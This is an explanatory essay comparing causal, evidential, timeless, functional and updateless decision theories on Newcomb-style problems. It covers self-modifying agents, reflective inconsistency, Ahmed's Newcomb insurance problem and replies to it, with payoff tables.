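|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecast or matching act depends on | The published code | The code both copies share | A model of the participant | The traveller's face and voice | A model of the person asked |
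| Common cause | Two boxes | Defect | Two boxes | Keep the money | Refuse |
| Disposition | Two boxes | Cooperate only if bound before the copying | One box only if bound before the forecast | Pay only if bound in the desert | Pay only if bound before learning the result |
| Spohn | Two boxes | Cooperate if decided before the copying | One box if decided before the forecast | Pay if decided in the desert | Pay if decided before learning the result |
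| Possible simulation | One box if the Predictor ran the code | Defect | One box if the Predictor simulates | Keep the money | Pay if the Predictor simulates |
| Readable players | Two boxes | Defect | Two boxes | Keep the money once the driver cannot respond | Refuse |
| Timeless or functional | One box | Cooperate | One box | Pay | Refuse if it first takes the toss into account |
| Updateless | One box | Cooperate | One box | Pay | Pay |

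### What a causal agent would rewrite itself to do

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would fix some of these results but not others. Like the program that rewrites itself on 1 March, it has no causal reason to one-box for a Predictor who examined it before the rewriting. The rewriting cannot affect that Predictor's forecast, so the agent earns $1,000 more if its new program two-boxes in such cases. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that the new program would two-box even if the earlier Predictor correctly foresaw the rewriting, and that any programs it creates would keep the same cut-off.

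Soares and Fallenstein show how this exception could be expensive. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

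A CDT agent thinks the change cannot affect a forecast based on its old code. If the virus comes anyway, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. An agent that was sure the forecast would lead the researcher to release the virus would therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. If it instead reasoned that the forecast would reflect its current decision, it would make the change, and the researcher would have no reason to release the virus.

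### Whether this is a reason for a timeless theory

Yudkowsky calls a way of making decisions reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it would rather use a different one. He accepts that this is not always a fault. If someone threatened to kill your daughter unless you chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, you would want to become an alphabetical chooser, whatever theory you followed.

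Yudkowsky considers only problems where the result depends on what kind of decision the agent makes, not on how the agent reaches it. He imagines Gloria, who always makes the decision that leads to the best results in such problems. Before the Predictor's examination, a follower of CDT would like to be Gloria, but Gloria one-boxes even if she first hears of the problem when the boxes are already in front of her. Yudkowsky concludes that we should look for a general theory that would make Gloria's choices.

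He also suggests that a causal agent who could make any resolution would turn herself completely into Gloria. In Soares and Fallenstein's later result, such an agent would become like Gloria only for problems that begin after the resolution.

Causal theorists reply that the agent's preferences stay the same. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. CDT gives different advice at the two times because committing to one box early has an effect that choosing one box late does not. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, James Joyce's two-boxer Rachel wishes she had Irene's options but does not approve of Irene's choice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational person's plans can conflict with her later choices.

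This reply shows that CDT is coherent, but a follower of CDT may still have to pay for a way to bind herself when Gloria would get the same result for free. Yudkowsky's argument does not cover a Predictor that uses categories. The contents of the box then depend on the participant's category as well as on what kind of decision he or she makes, so the problem falls outside the class that Yudkowsky considers fair. In Sjölander's terms, Δ could be zero, in which case nobody would gain a million by adopting Gloria's way of deciding.

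EDT is reflectively inconsistent too. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda problem, an experimenter gives you one of two sodas at random. One makes you unconsciously want chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000. The other makes you unconsciously want vanilla and comes with nothing. You then choose an ice cream and receive $1,000 if it is vanilla. Before drinking, a follower of EDT would commit to vanilla, because an early commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. After drinking, she would choose chocolate, because that choice is evidence that she got the soda with the $1,000,000. CDT and timeless decision theory recommend vanilla at both times.

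### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers often say that a one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes, whatever the Predictor forecast. Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem turns this complaint against CDT. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, you must bet on whether the forecast was right:

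- If you bet that it was right, you win $25 if it was and lose $75 if it was not.
- If you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 if it was and lose $25 if it was not.

There are four strategies:

| Strategy | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

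Suppose the Predictor is 80 per cent accurate. When the time comes to bet, betting that it was right is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$5. CDT and EDT both recommend betting that it was right.

When you choose between the boxes, you know that you will make that bet. If p is your probability that the Predictor forecast one-boxing, taking one box is worth 125p − 75(1 − p), or 200p − 75, dollars. Taking two is worth $25. CDT therefore recommends one box if p is above one half and two boxes if it is below.

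Whatever the Predictor forecast, "take one, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take two, bet right", and "take two, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "take one, bet right". EDT recommends "take one, bet right", so it also recommends a strategy that pays $50 less than an alternative. Ahmed accepts this, because he only wants to show that the complaint does not favour CDT over EDT.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* replies that you control only your current choice. When you choose boxes, your later bet is like another person's act, and following CDT does not guarantee the best combination of acts by different people. Two defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. The reply is consistent, but it implies that CDT's advice can depend on whether you make the two choices together or one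 after the other.

Neal replies that no ordinary Predictor could create this problem. Suppose a follower of CDT chooses a whole strategy in advance. As she leans towards taking one box, she becomes more confident that the Predictor expected this, so "take two, bet wrong" looks better. As she leans towards taking two, "take one, bet wrong" looks better. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between these strategies until a hidden timer runs out. They look equally good to her only when she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely.

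Her final choice is then effectively random. If q is the probability that she takes one box, and an ordinary Predictor cannot foresee which way the switching will end, its accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is 0.5 when p is one half, whatever q is. But the accuracy must be above 0.75, because otherwise she would have no reason to bet that the forecast was right. Neal concludes that the Predictor would have to simulate her in detail. She might then be the simulation, and he argues that CDT would recommend "take one, bet right", as EDT does. With an almost perfect simulation, that strategy is worth about $125, and no other could be worth more.

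Neal's argument is strongest for people who choose a whole strategy in advance. People who choose one stage at a time can settle on either one box or two, because leaning towards either choice makes it look better. If their background influences their first guess about the forecast, an ordinary Predictor might be able to predict their choice. Neal doubts that a first guess should decide the choice after careful thought, but the Predictor only needs people whose first guess does in fact decide it.

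Other problems are meant to show the same weakness. Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* argues that CDT can lead to a guaranteed loss over a series of choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a single choice that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box they predicted you would not buy. To you, at least one box seems to have at least an even chance of holding $3, so according to CDT, buying it has an expected profit of at least 50 cents. But if the seller correctly predicts three-quarters of purchases, buyers lose 25 cents on average. Neal wonders whether his reply to Ahmed would also work here.

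### Where the accounts really disagree

The accounts disagree about what the agent chooses. A two-boxer chooses a single act by one person or program, so the two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose separately. Spohn's agent chooses a decision, including any side effects it has. A follower of FDT chooses the output of a function, so the copies make a single shared choice. A follower of updateless decision theory chooses a policy that also covers events that did not happen, such as the coin landing heads.

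The explanations also differ on when the choice is fixed. On the dispositional account, the choice that matters may be made before the agent hears of the problem. Spohn holds that it is made once the agent has sincerely decided. Neal holds that people can always reconsider, so what matters is what they can still affect. On timeless and updateless theories, the time of the decision does not matter in this way, and the program should make the same choice in March whether the Predictor studied its code in February or April.

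Finally, the explanations disagree about what to credit for the gain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and think it would be strange if some other theory were correct. A causal theorist could be just as glad, and could even pay for her lessons in FDT if they came early enough to affect the forecast. If she later one-boxed and received the million, the causal theorist would credit the lessons, while Yudkowsky and Soares would credit her way of choosing.
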